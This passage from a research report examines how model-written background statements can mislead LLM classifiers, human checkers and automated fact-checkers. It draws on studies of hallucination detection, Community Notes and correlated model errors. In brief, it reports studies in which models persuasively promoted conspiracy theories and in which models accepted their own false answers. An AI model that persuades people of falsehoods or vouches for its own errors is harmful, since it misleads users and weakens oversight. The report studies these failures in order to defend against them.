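A set of statements can also be slanted even when each one is neutral and true, and checking them one at a time won't reveal the slant. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) added accurate documents that supported only one side of a controversial issue to a collection that models searched before answering questions. When these made up an average of 18.9% of the documents on a topic, the answers of all four models shifted towards that side, and larger shares produced larger shifts. As a remedy, they give the model two documents in favour, two against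 and one neutral, which could work for stance detection too.

### From wrong labels to wrong conclusions

Researchers usually want labels so they can count them and compare groups. A classifier can be accurate enough to seem trustworthy and still get the comparison wrong.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, had 18 models produce 13 million labels, and tested 2,361 hypotheses with them. One was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they checked whether the model's labels led to the same conclusion as human labels. They combined three kinds of error:

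risk of a wrong conclusion = (false findings + missed findings + reversed findings) / 2

The first term is a share of the hypotheses for which the human labels showed no significant difference, and the other two are shares of the hypotheses for which the labels did show one. Dividing the sum by two gives both groups equal weight. For GPT-4o, the three rates were 26.3%, 31.7% and 4.3%, so its risk was 31%. The smallest models had a risk of about 50%, nearly as high as the 53% for random labels.

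All 18 models are now old, and current ones probably do better, but accuracy was a poor guide to the risk of a wrong conclusion. In one task, some labels had an F1 of 93% and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. That risk depends on whether the errors fall evenly on the groups being compared.

False background can concentrate errors on one person, because the same statement often accompanies every post about them. Suppose a researcher compares 1,000 posts about Councillor Hale with 1,000 about Councillor Reed, and 30% of each set are hostile. The model generates a false statement about a scandal involving Hale, which causes the classifier to label 70 of the 700 non-hostile posts about Hale "against". The classifier still labels 96.5% of the 2,000 posts correctly. But measured hostility is now 37% towards Hale and 30% towards Reed, a difference that would arise by chance in only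 about one in a thousand studies. If the 70 errors had been split equally between the councillors, the researcher would correctly have found no difference.

(Baumann and colleagues varied the model and the wording of the prompt, not the background, so their figures can't be read as the effect of bad background.)

The choice of background gives researchers another way to get the result they want, deliberately or not. Baumann and colleagues found that picking among the models and prompts in their study could produce a significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. They recommend registering the model and prompt before the analysis and reporting every combination tried. A team that adds background should also register its background statements and report every version it tried. Even 100 human labels, used alone, kept false findings to around 10%, although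 such a small sample will miss many real differences.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have classified the same posts with verified, unverified and deliberately false background, a comparison a team would need before paying for checks. The question tests vary whether a statement is true, but they don't involve labeling. The stance experiments do, but the background in them differs in source or slant, not in truth.

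Such an experiment would use posts whose labels depend on a fact they don't state, and would run each one five times:

1. with no background
2. with a statement that a person has verified
3. with whatever a model writes, unchecked
4. with a deliberately false statement
5. with a true but irrelevant statement of the same length

Using the same posts throughout is essential. *MemoReason* (2026) criticizes earlier tests that compared true and invented material using different questions, because the questions may not have been equally hard. Rewriting a whole passage causes a similar problem, because it also changes the sentence structure and the position of the evidence. The false statement should therefore differ from the verified one in a single fact. It should also be believable, because the model may easily reject an obvious error, such as a monument placed in the wrong capital.

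The analysis is simple. If w posts go from right to wrong when the false statement replaces the verified one, and g go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by (w − g)/n, where n is the number of posts. The standard error of that fall is:

√(w + g − (w − g)²/n) / n

When answers go from right to wrong on 60 of 500 posts and from wrong to right on 20, accuracy falls by 8 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.75. The true drop is then probably between 4.6 and 11.4 points, which is precise enough to be useful.

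Comparing prompts that contain false or verified statements against prompts with no background would also measure the harm from a false statement and the benefit of a true one. These measurements would replace two of the invented numbers in the earlier calculation of what checking saves.

The gap between the results with verified and unchecked background would show the most that checking could improve them on those posts. The deliberately false statements help to explain a small gap. If they do little damage, the classifier isn't relying much on the background. If they do a lot, the model's unchecked statements were probably mostly true, and the team should repeat the experiment with less famous people before deciding that it can do without checkers.

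## Whether human checkers catch false background

Human checking is worthwhile only if people notice the false statements. No published experiment seems to have measured whether they do for background given to a classifier, so the evidence comes from similar tasks: moderating posts shown with an explanation, checking claims, reviewing suggested labels and rating notes on X.

### Moderators who read an explanation

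The closest early experiment is in *BIASX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023), where 454 crowdworkers acted as moderators and judged the same 30 posts. Ten posts were easy, ten were subtly toxic and ten only looked toxic. The researchers chose the 20 hard posts from those a trained classifier had got wrong, keeping only posts whose correct label they considered clear.

Each participant worked in one of four conditions:

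- no explanation
- the name of the group the post might target, and nothing else
- an explanation written by experts (the researchers themselves)
- an explanation written by GPT-3.5

A full explanation either named the group and stated the stereotype, or gave the reason the post was harmless, such as "Uses profanity without prejudice or hate".

On the subtly toxic posts, expert explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points, and GPT-3.5's explanations raised it by 2.4. The model's explanations helped less, largely because only six of the ten were correct. One of the wrong ones described an implicitly toxic post as harmless. With that explanation, 39.8% of participants judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% without an explanation.

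Participants didn't always follow the explanations they read. Those given expert explanations, which were all correct, still misjudged 36% of the subtly toxic posts. But participants seem to have been poor judges of the explanations' quality. About 78% of those given expert explanations said these made them more aware of subtle stereotypes, as did 77% of those given GPT-3.5's.

Participants judged the posts without being asked to verify the explanations, and people told to look for mistakes might find more. The explanations nearly stated the label, so the experiment is better evidence about label leakage than about false facts. The 60% figure is also based on only ten posts.

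### Checking a claim with the model's opinion beside it

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowdworkers each judged whether 20 claims were true, and half of the claims were false. The claims came from a game in which players write statements based on Wikipedia to fool other players, and each claim took at least two sentences of evidence to check.

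Five groups of 16 people saw different material. ChatGPT, given the same Wikipedia passages, wrote the explanations and judged 78% of the claims correctly. The table splits people's accuracy by whether ChatGPT was right, including for the groups that never saw its verdict.

| Shown with the claim | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
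| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Averaged over all claims, people did equally well with the explanation and the passages (74% and 73%), and the explanation took 1.0 minutes per claim instead of 2.5. But on the claims the model got wrong, which are the ones a checker needs to catch, people did worse with the explanation than with no help.

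Participants spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Many said that an explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the subject. Those who caught a mistake had most often noticed ChatGPT contradicting itself, for example by calling a claim false and then giving facts that supported it. A one-sentence background statement has little room for such a contradiction.

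The claim corresponds to a background statement, the explanation to the model's defence of it, and the group with passages to checkers who open a source. If that group's 73% accuracy applied equally to true and false statements, checking would prevent about 15 errors in the earlier cost example, not 82.5. That estimate is probably too low, because the claims were written to deceive and most statements about who holds an office are not. Still, it suggests that assuming checkers catch 80% of false statements is optimistic for hard cases.

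ChatGPT has improved greatly since 2023, so newer versions would give fewer wrong explanations. We have less reason to think that people have become better at resisting them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Across several leading models, the researchers found no consistent advantage for the true side. People rated the model that promoted the conspiracy as more informative, and trusted AI more afterwards.

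Those models had the task of persuading people, which a model writing background normally doesn't. More encouragingly, later corrections reversed the effect, so a second checker might correct false background that the first one missed.

### Reviewing suggested labels

Many teams instead have a person approve the model's label at the end. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), with 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people labelled each excerpt, choosing from 20 themes such as "Mistrust or Skepticism".

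One group worked without suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's suggested labels as plain text, as text that disclosed the suggestions came from AI, or already highlighted on the form. The share of GPT-4's labels that at least three of the five people also chose was 40% in the group without suggestions and 81–87% in the groups that saw them, depending on the format.

People took longer per excerpt with GPT-4's suggestions (66–79 seconds) than without them (54 seconds), though part of the increase came from an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. With the suggestions, people felt more confident and reported understanding the task better. They failed simple comprehension questions about as often as they did without suggestions, so carelessness doesn't explain the shift.

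The effect on research findings could be large. Working alone, the crowd applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts, making it the least common reason for getting vaccinated. When the crowd saw GPT-4's suggestions as text, the count rose to 19, tied with the second most common reason, so anyone summarizing what New Yorkers had said would have reached a different conclusion.

Reviewed labels also made the models look better than they were. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against labels people chose alone and 0.79 against labels they chose after seeing its suggestions. Llama 3.1's rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. A team that tests background knowledge against human-reviewed labels could therefore conclude that any background works, whether or not it does.

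This evidence strongly supports hiding the proposed label from whoever checks the background, although none of it involved background statements. It also weakens the case for reviewing labels instead, at least when the reviewer sees the model's answer first.

### AI-written notes on X

Community Notes is the largest working system in which models write context and people decide whether to use it. In May 2026, Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, found that eight AI contributors had written 50.3% of all visible notes. According to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, X's own Community Writer wrote 41% of the notes proposed in June 2026 and 52% of those published.

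The system's software discarded roughly 70–88% of its draft notes before any volunteer rated them, depending on which queue the post came from. Of the posts for which it submitted a note, 8–11% ended up with a published note.

Other counts of the acceptance rate vary. The think tank R Street examined 31,464 AI notes from September 2025 to March 2026 in *AI Writers on Community Notes*.

| Analysis | AI notes published | Human notes published |
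|---|---|---|
| R Street | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Li and Bakker (one AI writer) | 13.1% | 18.0% |

The order reverses in the last row because that row compares notes on the same posts. People had usually written their notes first, so those notes collected more ratings.

These percentages don't measure how many false notes the raters caught. In R Street's data, raters rejected only 2.3% of AI notes, while 71.5% never got a verdict because too few people rated them or the support came from one political side. A "not helpful" rating also doesn't mean that a note is false, since half of these ratings on AI notes included the complaint that the post didn't need a note.

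The measured delay depends on the starting point. R Street found a median of 6.0 hours from a note's submission to a verdict, practically the same as for human notes (6.3 hours). The average was over 20 hours because some notes wait for days. Most of a post's audience may have already seen the post by then. Laprevotte cites research in which notes historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement had occurred.

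X's paper reports how often and how quickly people approve AI notes, but not how many of the published ones are false. The best accuracy figure it cites is that 97% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but those notes were written before AI writers joined.

Raters have caught false background in individual cases. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes two AI notes that raters blocked. One said that an incident in September 2025 took place after Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021, and the other called him a "private citizen". Models with outdated knowledge make errors like these, but an error about who is president is especially easy to spot.

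A third false note did damage even though it was never approved. It claimed that an MSNBC video of a protest in Boston was from 2017, when the protest had happened that month. Someone took a screenshot of the draft, and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it, which he later deleted. A classifier would have a similar problem if searches of its background store could return unapproved entries as well as approved ones.

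Raters also keep out true notes. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) recounts a claim that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The evidence was a screenshot of the Associated Press results page, taken while the page was updating. The Associated Press, the state's governor and law enforcement all disputed the claim. Both people and AI writers submitted notes, but none passed. DiResta, who runs an AI note writer and approves each of its notes before submission, blames the rule that raters from different sides must agree.

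This may be common with election claims. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, examined false claims about the midterms and found that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of them, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). That figure includes posts for which nobody proposed a good note, so raters are not responsible for all of the failures.

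Rating AI notes differs from checking background for a classifier in two ways. A typical AI note gets ratings from about 12 people, far more than a research team could afford to hire for each background statement. Those people also judge whether the note would help a reader of a misleading post, whereas background for a classifier has to be true and relevant to a label, and most of it doesn't correct anything. For example, "Trump is running for the Republican nomination" would be useful in a prompt even though it would be useless as a note.

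### Which designs help

Showing sources helps most when the model's own explanation is hidden. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people who read only the passages were right on 54% of the claims that ChatGPT got wrong. People who read the same passages along with ChatGPT's explanation were right on only 43%, even though they took slightly longer. With 16 people per group, the exact gap is uncertain, but there is no sign that the explanation helped anyone find an error. A checking form should therefore show the statement and the source, and leave out the model's explanation.

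Checkers also need sources that contain the answer. The ten passages included all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims, and people did much worse on the rest. The checkers could not answer "unknown".

Showing people arguments for and against a claim corrects some errors but introduces others. When ChatGPT argued both sides, people's accuracy rose from 35% to 56% where its single explanation had been wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% where it had been right. A model can make a good case for something false. Joe Torre ranked fifth in baseball history for wins as a manager, but ChatGPT's argument for the claim that he ranked third repeated the error and misled some readers. Overall, people did no better with the two arguments than with the passages.

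Asking checkers for their judgement before showing them the model's answer looks promising, because Schroeder and colleagues found that people who worked alone often chose different labels from people who saw suggestions. That comparison doesn't test having the same person answer first and then possibly change their mind. Si and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Buçinca and colleagues which found that forcing people to stop and think can reduce overreliance on AI, but Si and colleagues did not try this themselves.

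For the Bill Cosby meme, the form would ask "Who is the man in this picture?" before showing Gemini's answer. A checker who recognized Cosby would name him, and the conflict with the sitcom father Gemini had named would be obvious. A checker who didn't would have to write "don't know", and the team would know to find someone else. If the form showed Gemini's answer first, the team couldn't distinguish that checker's approval from an informed one. The method is less useful for obscure facts, such as who represents the north ward, because hardly anyone knows them from memory.

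Adding checkers helps less if they have all seen the same suggestion. In Schroeder and colleagues' main experiment, all five people agreed with only 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without suggestions, and with 38% when the form had highlighted those labels in advance. Researchers normally treat high agreement as a sign of reliability, but here much of it came from the highlighting. Each checker should answer separately, before seeing the answers of the model or the other checkers.

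Political balance also matters. In the *BIASX* experiment, more liberal participants were more accurate on every type of post, though some of this may be agreement with the researchers, who had set the correct answers. De and colleagues found that Grok's notes improved less when it revised them on the advice of people with strongly one-sided rating records. Nearly half of people's suggestions were impossible to verify because they contained neither a link nor a testable claim.

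A balanced panel can settle its disagreements by averaging, as in Allen and colleagues' study of laypeople and news articles, or by requiring both sides to agree, as X does. Requiring agreement on background statements will mostly exclude statements about the most divisive politicians, so their posts go to the classifier without background while everyone else's posts get it. A researcher comparing politicians would then be comparing results from two different procedures. Averaging lets in more disputed statements but avoids most of this problem. With either method, the team should report how many statements about each person it left out.

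### Who someone is and what someone meant

When two checkers disagree about whether the man in the meme is Cosby, a reliably captioned photograph can show who is right. They can work out which Robert Spencer a tweet advertises by looking up the book's title in a library catalogue. Catching 35% of the errors on questions like these is a poor result, and better sources or more time should improve it.

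Judging what an author implied is different from checking a fact. Before their main experiment, Schroeder and colleagues had 15 people label the same New York excerpts, and agreement was low to medium depending on the label. The crowd found 4 excerpts for "Basing decisions on data" on its own and 19 with GPT-4's help. The first number may be too low, or the second too high. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's interpretation of some categories may differ from the crowd's. In that case, when people adopt its suggestions, the meaning of the category changes even though nobody has made a clear mistake.

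A checker's approval is weaker evidence for an interpretation than for a fact. A checker who approves "Hale has represented the north ward since 2019" has presumably found it in a record, but one who approves "the author is mocking Hale" has only found it plausible, and a model can make several incompatible readings plausible. It would be better to have two or three informed people write down what they think the post implies before they see any model's version, and to keep their disagreements in the data.

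A statement can also be true but irrelevant. R Street describes an AI note that correctly said a public figure was at a security conference in Germany. The post it was attached to was about the discussion at the conference, not the person's location. A checker who looked up the location would have approved the statement, and only someone who understood the post's point could have seen that it was irrelevant.

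### A trial of checkers

A useful trial would start with background that a current model wrote for a random sample of real posts. Specialists with plenty of time would first use records to establish which statements were true, without seeing the checkers' answers. They would mark interpretations separately, since those have no definitive correct answer.

The researchers would then assign ordinary checkers at random to one of these designs:

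1. the statement alone
2. the statement with a source
3. the checker's own answer first, then the statement with a source
4. the second design, with three checkers of different politics working separately

The main results would be the share of false statements that checkers caught under each design, the share of true statements they wrongly rejected, and the time they took. Both shares are needed because a checker who rejects everything would catch every false statement.

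The number of false statements decides how large the trial has to be. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catching a share p₁ and a share p₂ of them, at the usual 5% significance level, each design needs about:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For 50% against 70%, n is about 90. If 10% of the model's statements are false, that means checking 900 statements per design, and if only 2% are false, 4,500. (It takes more if the same checkers judge many statements each, because their answers are not independent.)

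Planting false statements would make the trial cheaper but also make the checkers' task easier. Checkers who have just approved 49 true statements may read the fiftieth less carefully than they would if every second statement were false. Half the claims in Si and colleagues' study were false, so their results may overstate how well people do when errors are rare. A sensible compromise would be to plant a few false statements and report the results for them separately from those for the model's own errors.

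Finally, the researchers would run the classification experiment proposed earlier, using the background that checkers approved under each design. Another group would spend the same number of hours correcting labels without reading any background. If checked background led to better labels than unchecked background, but no better than this group's, the checkers would be catching false statements, though having them correct labels instead would work at least as well.

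## What automated checks can do

Experts spent more than 400 hours building *DeepFact* (2026), a test set of 944 claims from long research reports. That is about 25 minutes per claim, compared with the two minutes assumed in the earlier cost example. Software takes seconds per claim, so the question is whether it can replace human checkers or should only choose which statements they review.

ChatGPT once wrote that Hillary Clinton was born in New York City, but she was born in Chicago. If somebody had posted "So proud of our hometown girl!" in 2000, when Clinton was running for the Senate in New York and opponents called her an outsider, the post would probably have been sarcastic. Supplying the false birthplace as background could lead a classifier to label the post sincere.

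### Asking the same model again

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, start from the idea that a model repeats what it knows and varies what it makes up. The model writes the same background another N times, usually 20, with some randomness. A model then reads each new version and answers whether it supports the original sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average:

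score = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N

If 15 of the 20 versions put Clinton's birth in Chicago and five in New York, the score is 0.75 and the sentence looks doubtful. If all 20 name New York, the score is 0 and the sentence passes. A version that never mentions her birthplace doesn't support the sentence, so it should also count as "no". For short background statements, asking for the birthplace 20 times would be better than comparing 20 paragraphs.

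Manakul and colleagues tested this on 238 passages by GPT-3, mostly about people. Annotators judged 73% of the sentences at least partly false. Comparing the passages with GPT-3's other versions gave average scores that had a correlation of 0.78 with the human ratings. Comparing them with the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article instead raised the correlation to 0.86.

### Asking a separate question

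A model can also get a fact wrong in a long answer and right when someone asks about that fact alone. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, use this in four steps:

1. The model writes a draft, which says that Clinton was born in New York City.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test it, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
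3. It answers each question in a new prompt that doesn't contain the draft.
4. It compares the answers with the draft and rewrites what conflicts.

In the paper's example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, but answered "Chicago" when asked separately where she was born, and the final list left her out. Hiding the draft during this check helps because a model tends to repeat an earlier mistake if it is in the prompt. Open questions also worked better than yes-or-no ones, since models tend to agree with whatever the question proposes.

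The experiments used Llama 65B, an open model from 2023. About 17% of the names in the model's lists were right, but it answered about 70% of the separate questions correctly. On biographies, the method raised the FActScore from 55.9 to 71.4 and cut the average number of facts from 16.6 to 12.3. By our calculation, the method removed about half of the wrong facts and very few of the right ones. For very rare facts, though, a system with web search did better.

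### Looking for evidence

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, checks claims against evidence from outside the model. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its steps. A model splits the text into claims and rewrites each one to make sense on its own, so "She was born in New York City" becomes "Hillary Clinton was born in New York City". For each claim, the model decides whether it is relevant, writes up to five Google queries, and judges whether the results support it. One claim can take 13 calls, eight to the model and five to Google.

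Any biography of Clinton would expose the error, but other claims are harder to check. Zheng and colleagues compared several checkers on two collections of claims, the second annotated by people.

| Checker | Searches per text | Unsupported claims accepted, first collection | Unsupported claims accepted, second collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | none | 74% | 61% |
| SAFE, using GPT-4.1 | 107 | 64% | 66% |
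| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | none | 69% | 42% |
| EAVer | 3 | 42% | 36% |

On the second collection, GPT-4.1 accepted slightly more unsupported claims with SAFE's searches than with no searches. Zheng and colleagues trained EAVer, a much smaller model, to group related claims, search only when its confidence is low, and reuse what it finds. It did best with very few searches, but still accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims.

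Bad evidence can make a model less accurate at checking claims than no evidence at all. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), Opus 4.8 judged 63 claims with 81% accuracy when given no evidence, 87% when given the right evidence and 38% when given passages from a simple word-matching search. The model may have answered cautiously when the passages didn't settle the claim. On a set of 55 climate claims, the poor passages lowered accuracy by only nine points. Both samples are small, but the 49-point difference between good and bad evidence in the first set is too large to dismiss.

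### Wrong source, or wrong use of the right one

Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Verification*, built a checker to tell whether a system fetched the wrong text or gave a wrong answer despite having the right text. For example, a system looking up Hillary Clinton's birthplace can fetch a page about Clinton, Iowa, or it can fetch her biography and still wrongly answer "New York". The first error calls for another search, while the second only requires generating the answer again.

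The checker was a small language model with 250 million parameters. It took the question, the retrieved passage and the answer as input, and gave one of three verdicts: the passage doesn't help, the answer doesn't reflect the passage, or neither problem is present. Baek and colleagues labelled its training examples automatically. They counted a retrieval failure if the passage didn't contain the correct answer, and an unfaithful answer if the passage did contain it but the system's answer shared no words with the passage. They averaged the checker's output over five wordings of the instruction to make the verdict more stable. After a failure, the system searched again or wrote a new answer, up to three times, and withheld any answer that still failed.

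Retrieval caused most of the failures. On one set of questions, the checker's verdicts were right 78% of the time, compared with 66% for ChatGPT in the same role. With a 3-billion-parameter model writing the answers, the share that were exactly right rose from 14% to 58%, but the 58% covers only answers that the checker let through, so it overstates the improvement. The automatic labels were also crude. For example, a passage about Clinton giving a speech in Chicago would count as good evidence of her birthplace because it contains the word "Chicago".

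Small checkers are still attractive because they're cheap. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) compares one with a leading language model at judging whether evidence supports a claim. Their overall accuracy was statistically indistinguishable, and the leading model cost 187 times as much. However, the small checker accepted 23% of unsupported claims, while the leading model accepted 14%. For background statements, this difference probably matters more than the similar overall accuracy.

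### Can a model detect its own false statements?

Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, had models write true sentences from known facts, then make each false by changing one detail, such as a musician's nationality from Scottish to Irish. Each model then judged all its sentences, half of which were false.

| Model, reasoning step by step | False sentences caught (recall) | Flags that were right (precision) |
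|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58.2% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 58.4% | 84.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.5% | 89.2% |

Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5 Turbo caught only 21.9% of the false sentences. Even with reasoning, it caught fewer than 40% of those about people, the subject that matters most here. These models were old when the paper appeared, and they had written the errors on request, so the figures are a poor guide to what a current model would miss.

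The precision also depends on half the sentences being false. If only 10% were false, GPT-3.5 Turbo would still catch 58% of them, but it would wrongly flag 11% of the true ones, and its precision would fall to about 37%. Its accuracy would be 86%, below the 90% achieved by accepting every sentence. *The Future of Facts* (2026) uses that baseline as its standard for a useful checker. Accuracy is too harsh a test when accepting a false statement does more damage than losing a true one. In the earlier example, this checker would prevent about 39 errors, roughly half as many as the human checkers assumed there.

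In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), several current models guessed whether people or AI had written peer reviews and explained their guesses. Gemini 4 Argon, with Google Search, then checked 5,477 factual claims from these explanations. Of those it could assess, it judged 96% supported and 3% contradicted. These figures call for some caution, because Argon had written almost a third of the claims from which the checked ones came, and models may be more likely to accept their own errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) gave six models wrong answers to medical image questions without naming the writer. Each model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had written that answer itself.

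Model fees are unlikely to prevent automated checking. In *CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Liu and Chen (2025) had a model check each answer 12 times in different expert roles, using a Wikipedia summary, and combined the results by vote. Checking one language's data cost $10 with GPT-4o and $0.15 with DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 was also slightly better at locating errors in the English data.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

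In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted the mistakes that SelfCheckGPT would miss because a model repeated them in all 15 extra samples. Larger models made far fewer mistakes that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many that never varied. Semantic entropy, the measure of disagreement in meaning described earlier, scored 82–92% at detecting the varying mistakes and 36–54% at detecting the constant ones, where guessing would score 50%.

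Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found the same problem on graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. The rate must be much lower for simple facts about famous people, such as their birthplaces, but it could be high for an obscure senator. In *SAC3* (2023), an early test of checking with a second model, the second model did well on prime numbers but failed to catch errors about senators.

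A second model used to check the first may have learned the same mistake from the same web pages. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between accurate models, and between models from the same developer. So replacing both models with better ones may reduce errors but make the remaining ones harder to catch.

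Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false statement:

shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false statements that each checker accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the first checker accepts 10% and the second 5%. If their errors are independent, 0.5% of false statements pass both. If the first also accepts every false statement that the second accepts, 5% pass both. With a correlation of 0.36, about 2.9% do.

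### Do different models and sources help?

The usual response is to use a checker from another developer, and some evidence supports this. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of the mistakes that Qwen2.5 14B made consistently. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) measured how low a probability one model assigned to another's answer. On a broad multiple-choice test, this measure ranked wrong answers as more doubtful than right ones 73% of the time, compared with 59% for the answering model's own uncertainty. They suggest using it to choose answers for closer review, including by people.

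Gorbett and colleagues' later results are less encouraging. They paired 15 open models and used readings of the models' internal activity to judge whether each pair accepted the same claims. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another method of reading the internal activity. That share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a team should choose a second checker mainly for its accuracy.

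The task may explain much of the difference from Tan and colleagues' 9.6%. Their models had to produce an answer and could give many different wrong birthplaces, whereas a model that only accepts or rejects "Clinton was born in New York City" can be wrong in only one way. A team that uses a second model should therefore ask it "Where was Clinton born?" and compare the answers, as Chain-of-Verification does with one model.

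Outside sources are more independent, since a birth record doesn't depend on what either model learned. But five websites that copied one Wikipedia error count as one source, and a model may have learned the error from the same page. Agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from a source close to the event, such as an election authority's list of winners.

Disagreement among models is informative even when agreement isn't. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which compares models on programming work, treats disagreement as a strong sign that something is worth examining. When models disagree about background knowledge, a person can open the source to check it, which a vote among models doesn't do.

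### Routing statements to people

In an invented example, a model writes 1,000 distinct background statements, 100 of them false or seriously misleading. The team first sets aside 250 statements that are about recent events, defamatory or interpretive, regardless of what the software finds. Search results may be out of date for a recent event, many outlets may repeat the same unproven accusation, and no record can settle an interpretation. The other 750 concern stable facts about identity, such as birthplaces and past offices, and software compares each statement with a source.

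| Kind of statement and result | Number | False | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity fact, reliable source supports it | 629 | 9 | Accept automatically |
| Identity fact, no source found | 70 | 30 | Drop |
| Identity fact, sources or models disagree | 51 | 21 | Send to a person |
| Recent, defamatory or interpretive | 250 | 40 | Send to a person |

The software accepts nine of the 60 false identity facts (15%), close to the 14% for the expensive model in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*. As in the earlier example, people spend two minutes on each statement, catch 80% of the false ones and wrongly reject 5% of the true ones.

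| | False statements that reach the classifier | True statements lost | Checkers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 100 | 0 | none |
| People check everything | 20 | 45 | 33 hours |
| Routing | 21 | 52 | 10 hours |

Routing gives almost the same result as full human checking in less than a third of the time. If people catch only half of the false statements, which may be more realistic for hard ones, routing lets through about 40 and full human checking 50. In that case, the software does better than people on the simple facts. But if the software accepts 42% of the false identity facts, as Opus 4.8 did with unsupported claims when it had no search, routing lets through about 36 false statements instead of 21. Whether automatic acceptance is justified therefore depends on the source the software checks against, and a model's memory shouldn't count as a source.

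A model can also sort a claim wrongly, for example by filing "Hale only remembers the library when an election is near" under facts about a councillor's record. It is safer to automatically accept only a few kinds of fact, such as full name, birthplace, party and dates in office, and have a person check the rest. The source also has to be about the person in the post, as the Robert Spencer example showed.

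If people checked only the statements the software is least sure about, they would miss many errors. EAVer was right about 85% of the claims it marked as high confidence, 80% of the low-confidence ones and 67% of those in between. Zheng and colleagues suggest that moderately familiar claims lead to vague searches. Their example is the claim "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922." He received the 1921 prize in 1922, so many pages contain both years.

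People should also check some of the accepted statements, because the checker won't flag an error it shares with the writer. In the example, a random sample of 60 would have only about a 58% chance of including any of the nine false statements. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false claims among those that two models had both accepted. Depending on the dataset, 31–48% of the tenth it ranked highest were false, compared with 5–18% of a random selection. But the detector did much worse on unfamiliar datasets, and it needs access to the models' internal activity. Most teams will have to check a larger random sample or concentrate on the entries they attach to the most posts.

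If the team drops statements without a source, posts about councillors will lose more background than posts about senators, because sources are scarcest for local politicians. As with disputed statements, the team should report how many unsourced statements it left out for each person, and have someone search local records when many of them are about one person.
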